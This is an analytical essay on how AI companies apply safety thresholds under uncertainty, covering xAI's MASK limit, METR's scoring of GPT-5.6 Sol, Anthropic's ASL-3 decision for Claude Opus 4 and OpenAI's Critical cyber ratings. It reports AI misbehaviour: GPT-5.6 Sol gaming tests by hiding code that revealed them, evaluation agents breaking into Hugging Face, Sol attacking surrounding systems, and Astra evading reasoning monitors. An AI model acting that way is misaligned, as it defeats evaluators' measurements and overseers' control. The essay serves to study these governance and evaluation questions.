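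xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning form passed the 50% limit on lying by one percentage point, a worse result than the 43% of its predecessor, Grok 4. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that xAI no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. That is a reasonable correction, but xAI did not regrade Grok 4.20, so the cards don't show how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from the model and how much from the grading. A 50% limit would also have been much looser under the new grading, since both models xAI scored that way came in under 2%.

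Before any of these changes, the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected to the limit, arguing that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". People who fear losing control of AI worry about a model that deceives its developers in pursuit of its own aims, whereas MASK mostly tests whether a model will say something false when a prompt pushes it to. The two may be related, but xAI gave no evidence that a score of 49% was safe in this sense and 51% was not. xAI itself warned that a model might behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested.

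The biology and chemistry limit is harder to check. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported that its input filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests and none of the chemistry ones, which would be within the limit. When the requests included an attack designed to bypass the filter, it missed 20% of the biology requests and 12% of the chemistry ones. The model itself might have refused some of those, so the true answer rate could be lower. The framework did not specify whether the limit applied to requests that included an attack, and whether Grok 4.1 complied may depend on that. For Grok 4.20, the company wrote only that the filter refused "almost all direct requests", which might mean 96% or 90%.

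A precise figure can also come from a wrong setting that no one has noticed. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI found that the general refusal rates in its earlier cards came from the English prompts alone, although the test set covered six languages. The published figures were exact but covered less than readers would have assumed.

xAI (2026) issued a new framework effective 30 June 2026. It contains neither limit. The company now estimates the probability and severity of each risk, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the result is acceptable. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. The framework provides for "risk owners" who manage particular risks, but it does not identify who makes that judgment. In its Grok 4.5 card two weeks later, xAI described the MASK result as "a release indicator rather than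 a pass/fail result".

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) still refers to thresholds, reporting that the model scored below the company's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but the June framework gives no figures for them. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on VCT, about three times the 22% that xAI's earlier cards give for human experts. The threshold must therefore be above 67.4% or depend on something other than this score, but readers can't tell which.

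The new approach has some merit, because the MASK limit was a weak measure of the risk xAI attached it to, and a broader assessment could reveal dangers that two numbers would not. But outsiders can no longer make the kind of comparison anyone could make in August 2025, between 71.9% and 50%.

### One model, three time horizons

A number can also depend on hidden judgment even when the testers are careful and independent of the developer's safety team. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on a set of software tasks. It wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time.

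The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
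|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure credits the model only with work it did as asked. Counting it as a success makes sense if the concern is what the model could achieve by any means, since breaking into a test system is also a skill. Discarding these attempts avoids both assumptions, but it removed several of the long tasks that provide most of the information about a strong model, which left the interval too wide to be useful.

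Suppose a framework had required stronger safeguards above 40 hours. The model would not have needed them under METR's usual method, which gives 11.3 hours, but would have under either of the other two. A developer could make the rule mechanical by fixing the scoring method in advance, as METR in effect had, but METR wrote that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the usual method put the new model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. It compared the jump to 270 hours with a bathroom scale that adds thousands of pounds when somebody puts on boots.

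METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It drew on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the model did not reach even the High threshold for self-improvement, although OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Neither conclusion about self-improvement depended on the time horizon that METR had set out to measure.

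### What chance does to a fixed line

Even when scoring is clear, a fixed threshold will sometimes misclassify models because any test uses a limited number of tasks. Suppose a developer gives a model 100 tasks and treats 60 or more successes as crossing the threshold. The model's true success rate is the share it would solve given an unlimited supply of similar tasks. A model with a true rate of 55% should pass as safe, but it has an 18.3% chance of scoring 60 or more. A model with a true rate of 65% should be caught, but it has a 12.5% chance of scoring below 60.

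Lowering the line to 50 successes almost eliminates the misses, but it catches most of the harmless models too:

| Line | Model with a true rate of 55% wrongly flagged | Model with a true rate of 65% wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 18.3% | 12.5% |
| 50 of 100 | 86.5% | 0.07% |

Choosing between the two lines means deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If dangerous and safe models are equally likely, the lower line is better when a miss is more than about 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one model in ten is dangerous, a miss has to be more than about 49 times as bad. Whoever sets the line makes this judgment for everyone who later applies it.

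Using more tasks lowers both error rates. With 400 tasks and the line at 240, both fall below 3%. But good tasks are expensive, especially those that take a skilled person days, and a larger set doesn't correct a problem that affects every task, such as leaked answers or poor prompting.

Repeated testing also affects whether a model reaches the threshold. If a developer runs five fresh sets of 100 tasks and reports the lowest score, a model with a true success rate of 65% scores below the 60% threshold 48.7% of the time. If the developer reports the highest score, a model with a true rate of 55% reaches the threshold 63.6% of the time. A rule therefore needs to fix the number of attempts as well as the threshold.

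The same arithmetic applies to xAI's narrowest pass. MASK has 1,000 questions, so chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 1.6 points in either direction. A model with a true dishonesty rate of 51% would score 49% or lower about 11% of the time. Grok 4.1's score of 49% was therefore only weak evidence that its true rate was within the limit.

An expert who looks at the same 100 results faces the same noise and may see a pattern where there is only luck, so the noise is not an argument against having a line. The expert can ask for another test or consider other evidence, but a rule can provide for that too. For example, it could clear a model that scores below 50, flag one that scores above 70, and require 300 more tasks for scores in between.

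### Should the line measure risk instead?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that capability thresholds are a proxy for how much harm a model is likely to cause, which is what companies and governments care about. A risk threshold states the acceptable level of risk directly, for example by limiting how much a model may raise the probability of an attack that causes a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled because setting one requires someone to state how much risk is too much, and gives a reason for putting the capability threshold in one place and not another.

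A hypothetical company decides that its model may add at most 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. It estimates that 20 people a year would try to use the model for such an attack and that its help would raise each one's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. The model would then add 0.04 attacks a year, four times the limit. If filters stopped nine in ten of these people from getting any help, the figure would fall to 0.004 and the company could release the model. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so a capability threshold alone can't distinguish them.

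This threshold depends on uncertain estimates. Nobody knows whether 2, 20 or 200 people would attempt an attack. If both that number and the size of the model's help could be ten times too high or too low, the estimate runs from 0.0004 attacks a year to 4. The limit of 0.01 lies well inside that range, so two honest analysts could disagree about whether the risk exceeds it. The threshold was meant to be more principled than the quiz score it replaced, but it would then be harder to apply mechanically.

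Koessler and his co-authors accept this. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. In the example, 20 attempts and a limit of 0.01 allow the model to raise each person's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. No trial with volunteers could detect a difference that small, so the company would again have to rely on proxy tests, though it would have a reason for how strict to make them. Koessler and his co-authors think regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, and that these should play a more direct part in decisions if risk estimates improve.

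AI companies have since moved towards estimating risk without settling how much is acceptable. Anthropic's third policy introduced reports that the company describes as quantifying the risk across all its deployed models. xAI's June framework follows the vocabulary of the European Union's Code of Practice and requires an estimate of probability and severity, but it does not give the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Better forecasts do not remove the need to choose that level, which depends on how much danger people should have to bear for the sake of the benefits.

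California law supplies part of a risk threshold. The law's definition, which xAI reproduced in its December framework, covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It sets figures for the size of the harm but not its likelihood, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

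## Why did Anthropic activate ASL-3 before finding that Claude Opus 4 needed it?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which covers the testing of Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, describes this as a "precautionary, provisional action". Anthropic released Sonnet 4 the same day under the lower safeguard level, ASL-2, and ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up, for both models.

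The threshold in doubt concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic focused its own testing on biology, where the consequences could be largest.

### A warning from the previous model

Three months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2. According to its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the company was confident that this model was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold, but reaching that view took more work than usual. One team tests models for dangerous abilities and writes a report, and a second team criticises it. The first results were hard to interpret, so the teams went through several rounds of reports and criticism. Anthropic concluded that there was a "substantial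 probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

Anthropic decided to put ASL-3 safeguards on its next frontier model even if it had not yet found them necessary. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons. Anthropic wanted to be ready before its policy might require the protections, and it wanted to start early because it expected the first version to need improvement.

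The early start made the decision in May easier. A company that has not built its safeguards must delay a launch if it can't rule out that its model has reached the threshold, which gives it a strong reason to persuade itself that it can. Anthropic had already done much of the work, so it had less to lose by admitting doubt about Opus 4.

### Who has to prove what

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect eight days before Claude Opus 4 was released (a later section covers its changes). It required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one to go through the process. That meant either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of improvements in the techniques for getting more out of a model.

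To keep a model at ASL-2 after such an assessment, Anthropic had to make a case that it did not need stronger safeguards. This meant mapping the likely routes to catastrophe and running tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results, even from a version without safety training, and forecast whether the results would change before the next round of tests. If it could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which meant moving to ASL-3 and checking that ASL-4 was unnecessary.

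Anthropic's clause reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring stronger safeguards when there is doubt about whether a model is dangerous. A company that wants the lighter safeguards therefore has a reason to run good tests. Similarly, a drug company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. If a policy required stronger safeguards only after someone had shown that a model was dangerous, models that were untested or had inconclusive results would be exempt, and the developer would gain nothing from testing more thoroughly.

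The clause still leaves much to judgment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether their own company's case is good enough, and the policy gives no figure for how far below the threshold is sufficient. An earlier edition of Anthropic's policy used the words "sufficiently far below", so the company did not invent the test for Opus 4. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic also warned that there might be a substantial period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it could not rule the risk out to its satisfaction, as later happened with Opus 4.

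### The uplift trial

Anthropic's most direct test of whether Opus 4 helped people was a controlled trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The contractors SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

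The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Dividing by the control group's score gives an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant made critical mistakes, including those who used the models.

Anthropic had set cut-offs for this ratio. Based on its analysis of the threat, it estimated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. A score of 80% in the assisted group would also count as significant. It had published the same figures with Sonnet 3.7 in February, so it did not choose them after seeing how Opus 4 did.

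Because the control group scored 25%, however, even a perfect score would have been only 4 times as high. No model could have reached 5 times in this trial, so only the 80% line could have indicated danger. The lower cut-off of 2.8 times corresponded to a score of 70%, and Opus 4 scored seven points below that.

Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side of the only cut-off that could have cleared it. But Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. It hadn't set a number for how close was too close, though it had accepted an uplift of about 2.1 times for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic could use its judgment in applying the cut-offs because they weren't part of the policy. A commenter in *Why didn't they run agentic coding or tool use*, a LessWrong thread about the Sonnet 3.7 card, had already complained that the policy didn't define its threshold,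 while the card contained the numbers.

There were good reasons not to rely on the gap between 2.53 and 2.8. The trial was small, and Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points either way for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If that margin describes the spread among nine people in each group, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6, and on the trial's evidence alone there would be roughly a 30% chance that it was above 2.8.

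The ratio also depended on the grading rubric. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for Sonnet 3.7, but the figure was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. The cut-off stayed at 2.8 when the rubric changed. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion, the ratio would have been about 3.5, well over the cut-off, but nobody knows whether the old rubric would have had that effect.

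The trial may overstate the danger, because writing a plan requires no materials, laboratory skill or persistence. Anthropic described such trials as much weaker proxies for carrying out a plan, but applied a similar limit to this easier task as a precaution. Most other developers had no comparable evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

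### Tests that pointed in different directions

Anthropic's other biology tests had their own lines, and the results did not agree:

| Test | Line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules ASL-3 out, over 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| VCT, virology troubleshooting | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of questions (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
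| Evading DNA screening | A workable design that also evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| LAB-Bench, laboratory skills | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | Approaching human level |

In the long virology tasks, the model worked through the steps of acquiring a pathogen, including designing sequences and writing laboratory protocols. In the screening test, models had to design DNA that would assemble and also evade the checks for dangerous sequences that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Models produced designs that met one requirement or the other, but none that met both.

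Applying these thresholds mechanically could not have settled whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. If crossing any one of them were enough, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and even Sonnet 3.7 would all have needed it, because all three beat the experts on VCT. If a model had to cross all of them, none of the three would have needed it. Anthropic discounted VCT because earlier models had already passed it, and it considered the weapons questions unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. Its two system cards give Sonnet 3.7 different scores on those questions, 17 in February and 18 in May. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first virology task, above the threshold for ruling ASL-3 in, but Anthropic wrote only that the results increased its concern. The score was the model's best of five attempts, which may be why the company did not treat it as decisive.

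Anthropic also considered expert opinion. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models for three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, though it still made errors that would have stopped many people. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

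Anthropic's decision to keep Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 is harder to reconcile with the burden of proof. Sonnet 4 scored between 50% and 80% on both virology tasks, a range in which Anthropic's own rules required more evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model was still below the threshold for ruling ASL-3 in, but keeping ASL-2 required ruling ASL-3 out. Anthropic had also run the uplift trial on an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. It planned further tests but did not expect them to change its decision. The overall evidence supports treating the two models differently, since the Deloitte team found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. But Anthropic relied on judgment to separate them, and it accepted doubts about Sonnet 4 that it would not accept about Opus 4.

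### Ruling out ASL-4

Before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to show that the model did not need ASL-4. For weapons, the ASL-4 threshold covers models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by designing new weapons. One expert spent two days discussing weapon design with the models and concluded that Opus 4 was unlikely to help experts to a seriously concerning degree. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on questions about unusual biological engineering, compared with 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7. That test had no passing score, and Anthropic treated it as weak evidence.

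The models also attempted six computational biology tasks. They scored clearly below the lower line on four, but many of their outputs exceeded it on the other two. Some of the tasks had leaked answers, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was still far from the threshold.

That conclusion may well be right, but Anthropic had much more at stake in it. Version 2.2 required a full set of safeguards for ASL-3 and promised to describe those for ASL-4 in a future update. Under the same burden of proof, doubt about ASL-3 meant using protections that the company had prepared, while doubt about ASL-4 would probably have delayed the release until somebody worked out what protections to build.

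The research organisation Epoch AI examined whether Anthropic's evaluations supported the ASL-3 decision in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. It found that most public multiple-choice biorisk tests had quickly become too easy. Models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 but have since passed them on most of these tests, often with nearly perfect scores. Such tests are therefore better evidence for Anthropic's claim that it was unsure whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 than for a claim that the model was dangerous.

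### How much doubt is enough?

A company can also justify acting on doubt by comparing the losses from the two possible mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that stronger safeguards cause a loss of 1 whether or not they are needed, and that lacking them when they are needed causes a loss of 20. If the chance that they are needed is 2%, leaving them out causes an average loss of 0.4, so the company should leave them out. At 30% the average loss is 6, so the company should install them. The two choices are equal at 5%, so the company should install the safeguards whenever the chance is higher than that, even if it does not believe that the model is probably dangerous.

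On the reading above, the uplift trial left roughly a 30% chance that the true uplift exceeded 2.8 times. A written plan is a poor guide to what people could do in a laboratory, so suppose that only one in five models above that line would be dangerous in practice, and none below it. The chance that Opus 4 needed the safeguards would then be about 6%, just enough to justify them by this calculation.

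The break-even chance depends on the figures used. It is 20% if the harm from lacking needed safeguards is only 5 times the burden of adding them, and 10% if the harm is 20 times the burden but the safeguards would prevent only half of it. Someone who rates a catastrophe as a million times worse than that burden would upgrade at a chance of one in a million. No test could show that a capable model's risk is that low, so Sonnet 4 would have needed ASL-3 as well, and both models might have needed ASL-4. The argument works only if someone also estimates the burden of the safeguards.

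Anthropic reported that its filters required moderate extra computing power and would sometimes block legitimate requests. Achieving robust protection also took staff time from many teams that had other priorities. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the work, has written that he is uncertain whether this protection was worth the effort, though he believes Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the policy.

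The argument for acting early is stronger because one mistake is easier to correct than the other. A company can switch off a filter that proves unnecessary, but it cannot recover model weights after a thief has copied them. The policy does not set a probability, such as 5%, at which the company must act. If it had, Anthropic's staff would still have had to estimate the probability, but they would have been arguing about a stated level of doubt.

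### What the protections covered

To limit misuse, Anthropic used Constitutional Classifiers, language models that monitor requests and answers as they happen and block a narrow range of harmful information. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's defences. This focus suited the threat, because Anthropic's experts thought AI would help mainly in long projects requiring repeated interactions. The company also searched stored conversations for misuse, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and generated variations on known attacks to train better filters. Vetted organisations could obtain exemptions for legitimate work.

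Anthropic reported that, on a standard set of harmful requests, Opus 4 without the filters gave slightly more harmful answers than Sonnet 3.7, partly because it was better at biology. When Anthropic reran the biology requests with the filters on, they blocked every harmful answer. A determined attacker would be a much harder test, and Anthropic had already found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks in its own testing, for which it said it had found remedies.

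Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. Staff who needed access to the weights had to get approval from a second person, and company devices would run only approved software. A less common measure limited how quickly data could leave the systems where the weights were stored. Because the weights are very large files, a slow enough connection would give security staff time to notice a theft. Anthropic described its version of this limit as preliminary.

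The protections left several things out:

- The filters initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.
- The company did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work only in particular cases, or to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula for sarin.
- The security measures did not aim to stop governments that specifically target Anthropic, or employees with continuing access to the systems that handle the weights.

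Anthropic left the most capable attackers out of the scope of its security measures because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make them meaningfully more dangerous. The exclusion therefore depended on ruling out ASL-4, and if that conclusion was wrong, the measures were aimed at the wrong attackers.

### Did anyone find out whether Opus 4 needed them?

Anthropic meant the designation to be provisional. In its announcement, it said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not surpassed the threshold. That condition is easier to meet than the one in its policy, which requires the model to be sufficiently far below the threshold. The announcement also described the policy as allowing the company to err on the side of caution, but the policy's clause on doubt required the upgrade once Anthropic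 could not rule out that the model had surpassed the threshold.

As newer models appeared, settling the status of Opus 4 became less urgent. In August 2025 Anthropic released an updated version, Opus 4.1. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* lists the tests for ruling out ASL-4 first, followed by "additional" automated tests for ASL-3. According to *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty*, an essay on how such documents are written, Anthropic came to use Opus 4 as a practical reference point. Any model with similar or greater general capabilities gets ASL-3 safeguards, and the company reserves expensive uplift trials for weaker models near the boundary between ASL-2 and ASL-3.

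This rule takes few resources and is fairly easy to apply, but it uses Opus 4 as the benchmark for deciding which other models to treat as over the threshold, and Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 itself was over it. The essay points out that readers have to work out for themselves how general capability relates to chemical and biological weapons. For example, a model could be better than Opus 4 at writing software but no better at biology.

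In February 2026, more than nine months after the release, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high but could not make a good enough case that it was low. He called this the "grey zone" and used it as part of his argument for changing the policy. Anthropic had made a significant effort to settle the question, including a well-resourced randomized controlled trial whose results he expected soon. This was apparently the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, whose results Anthropic found ambiguous.

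An ambiguous result is likely when the task is difficult enough to be realistic. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete a laboratory procedure without help and 10% could complete it with a model's help. With 80 people in each group, about 4 would succeed without the model and 8 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test.

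## How have later cases of doubt been decided?

OpenAI faced the same kind of doubt in biology about two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching the High threshold, and it later said it had responded by strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests and working with outside experts. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf, and rated it High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). For biology, that rating requires tighter security and, before public release, safeguards against misuse. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had started preparing before it assigned the rating.

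It still treats its main models as High in biology, and it still hasn't settled whether they are. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classed the company's newest model, Astra, as High on a precautionary basis and allowed that laboratory trials might change this. Four tests informed the decision:

| Test | OpenAI's line | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
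|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra crossed three of the four lines, one of them only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This is a cautious way to score a model trained to refuse dangerous questions, since the model might know the answers. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that followed in the same month, crossed only two lines on its published scores, but OpenAI also treated it as High, so no fixed number of crossed lines decides the classification.

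### High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence

OpenAI also gave early warning in cybersecurity. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, scored 76% in November. Axios reported that by December OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High capability level.

OpenAI applied the High rating to another coding model in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each one took three skills: finding useful vulnerabilities, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It matched a test to each skill and set what it calls a canary threshold on each. A model that falls short on any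 test can't be High, but one that passes all three may still not be, because the tests leave out much of what makes real attacks hard, such as defenders who notice and react.

This is close to a bright-line rule for cases of doubt. The decision depends only on whether the model has passed three tests that a dangerous model would have to pass, not on whether it is dangerous.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all the tests, though it passed some only narrowly. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked consistency. On the consistency test, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. Each model made three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which chance could easily produce. The gap was clearer on simulated network attacks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8, although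 one success in 16 tries counted as completing a scenario.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found less reason to single out GPT-5.3-Codex. The general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking equalled or beat it in all three of Irregular's main categories, in a somewhat different testing setup, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a further set of long attack scenarios. A company looking for grounds to wait could have used these results. OpenAI instead trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, sent some risky traffic to a weaker model, and required people who often used its riskier functions to verify their identity. (A later section covers the dispute over whether it met every requirement for a High model.)

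OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) didn't clearly require the company to treat a model as over a threshold when test results left doubt. After a round of tests, its Safety Advisory Group could find the threshold crossed, find it not crossed, or ask for more research. Anthropic's policy at the time of Opus 4 explicitly required it to treat a model as over the threshold if it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI has done the same, but apparently as a practice rather than a commitment, so it could stop without amending its framework.

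Google DeepMind sets alert levels somewhat below its Critical Capability Levels, so that a model should trigger an alert before it reaches the level itself. In 2025 its model cards reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered the alert for cyberattacks and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company did not declare that either model had reached the corresponding Critical Capability Level. An alert calls for closer analysis and a plan, so a developer can admit concern early without committing to much. But a company can also report alerts for several models in a row without ever deciding whether any of them has reached the level.

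### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

Unlike the thresholds in the earlier cases, the Critical threshold in cybersecurity called for safeguards that developers did not know how to build. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human guidance, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's framework then requires the company to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

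The clause had never applied to a model, and OpenAI had left it unfinished. The company wrote in the same document that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to such a model.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. The announcement came in the aftermath of a separate failure in July, when OpenAI agents running a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

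| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other workloads too |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Found that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient |
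| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

Whether the framework required this halt depends on two details of its wording. The requirement applies to models with Critical capability, and from 7 August to 1 September OpenAI had said only that Astra might have it. Another passage covers models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, but it calls for extra safeguards during development and doesn't mention a halt. The requirement also lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, which it could do by listing them before building any.

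On the strictest reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra on 7 August and written a Critical standard before resuming. Instead, it announced stricter controls, stopped the activities that failed to meet them, and continued with the rest. On a lenient reading, announcing the controls amounted to specifying them, and nothing further had to stop. The company went well beyond what the lenient reading required by keeping its largest run on hold for another three weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new security requirements brought great cost and delay, and monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing used by the work it covered. But the threshold was not the only reason for the company's caution, because the Hugging Face break-in had already shown that the research environment was unsafe.

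Most of the evidence for the eventual finding came from experts. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI distrusted the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on a new set of 20 flaws disclosed after its training data ended.

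OpenAI's specialists therefore gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and watched without offering ideas. In 29 hours it broke out of a widely used browser, though the specialists later found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from the investigation as a whole that the model met the threshold.

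A stricter reader could have disagreed, because the threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems and these demonstrations covered one browser and one operating system. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges Irregular gave it in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have stayed at "cannot rule out", or argued that two systems aren't many. To its credit, it made the firmer finding against its own product. But the safeguards were ready by then, and the same announcement judged them sufficient, so the finding didn't stop anything.

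That shifted the doubt from what the model could do to whether the safeguards would hold. OpenAI could cite improvements. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task 56% of the time, and Astra never did. The company also limited who could use the most dangerous abilities. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an exploit under normal access, compared with 92% for vetted defenders.

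However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra could sometimes evade the systems that read its written reasoning when testers told it to. The UK's AI Security Institute had too little time to complete its tests of monitoring on longer tasks. The framework allows release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it sets no numerical threshold, and OpenAI's leaders made that judgment themselves. This fits Sunstein's warning about rigid rules, because discretion had moved from the visible question of whether Astra was Critical to whether its safeguards were sufficient, which outsiders find harder to check.

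### What happened after the first Critical model

GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for routine office work, also met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and was on general sale by 27 October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* reports that OpenAI released it to paying ChatGPT users and to developers with the protections built for Astra, at half the price of GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI's example of suitable work was reading invoices and entering them into accounting software.

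Selling a Critical model widely doesn't breach the framework if the safeguards are good enough. But the practical effect of the rating changed within weeks. In August, OpenAI stopped part of its research over the possibility of Critical capability, but when Terra was found to have it, the company reused an existing set of protections. The article still took its definition of Critical from the April 2025 text, which OpenAI had expected to update before any of its models reached that level.

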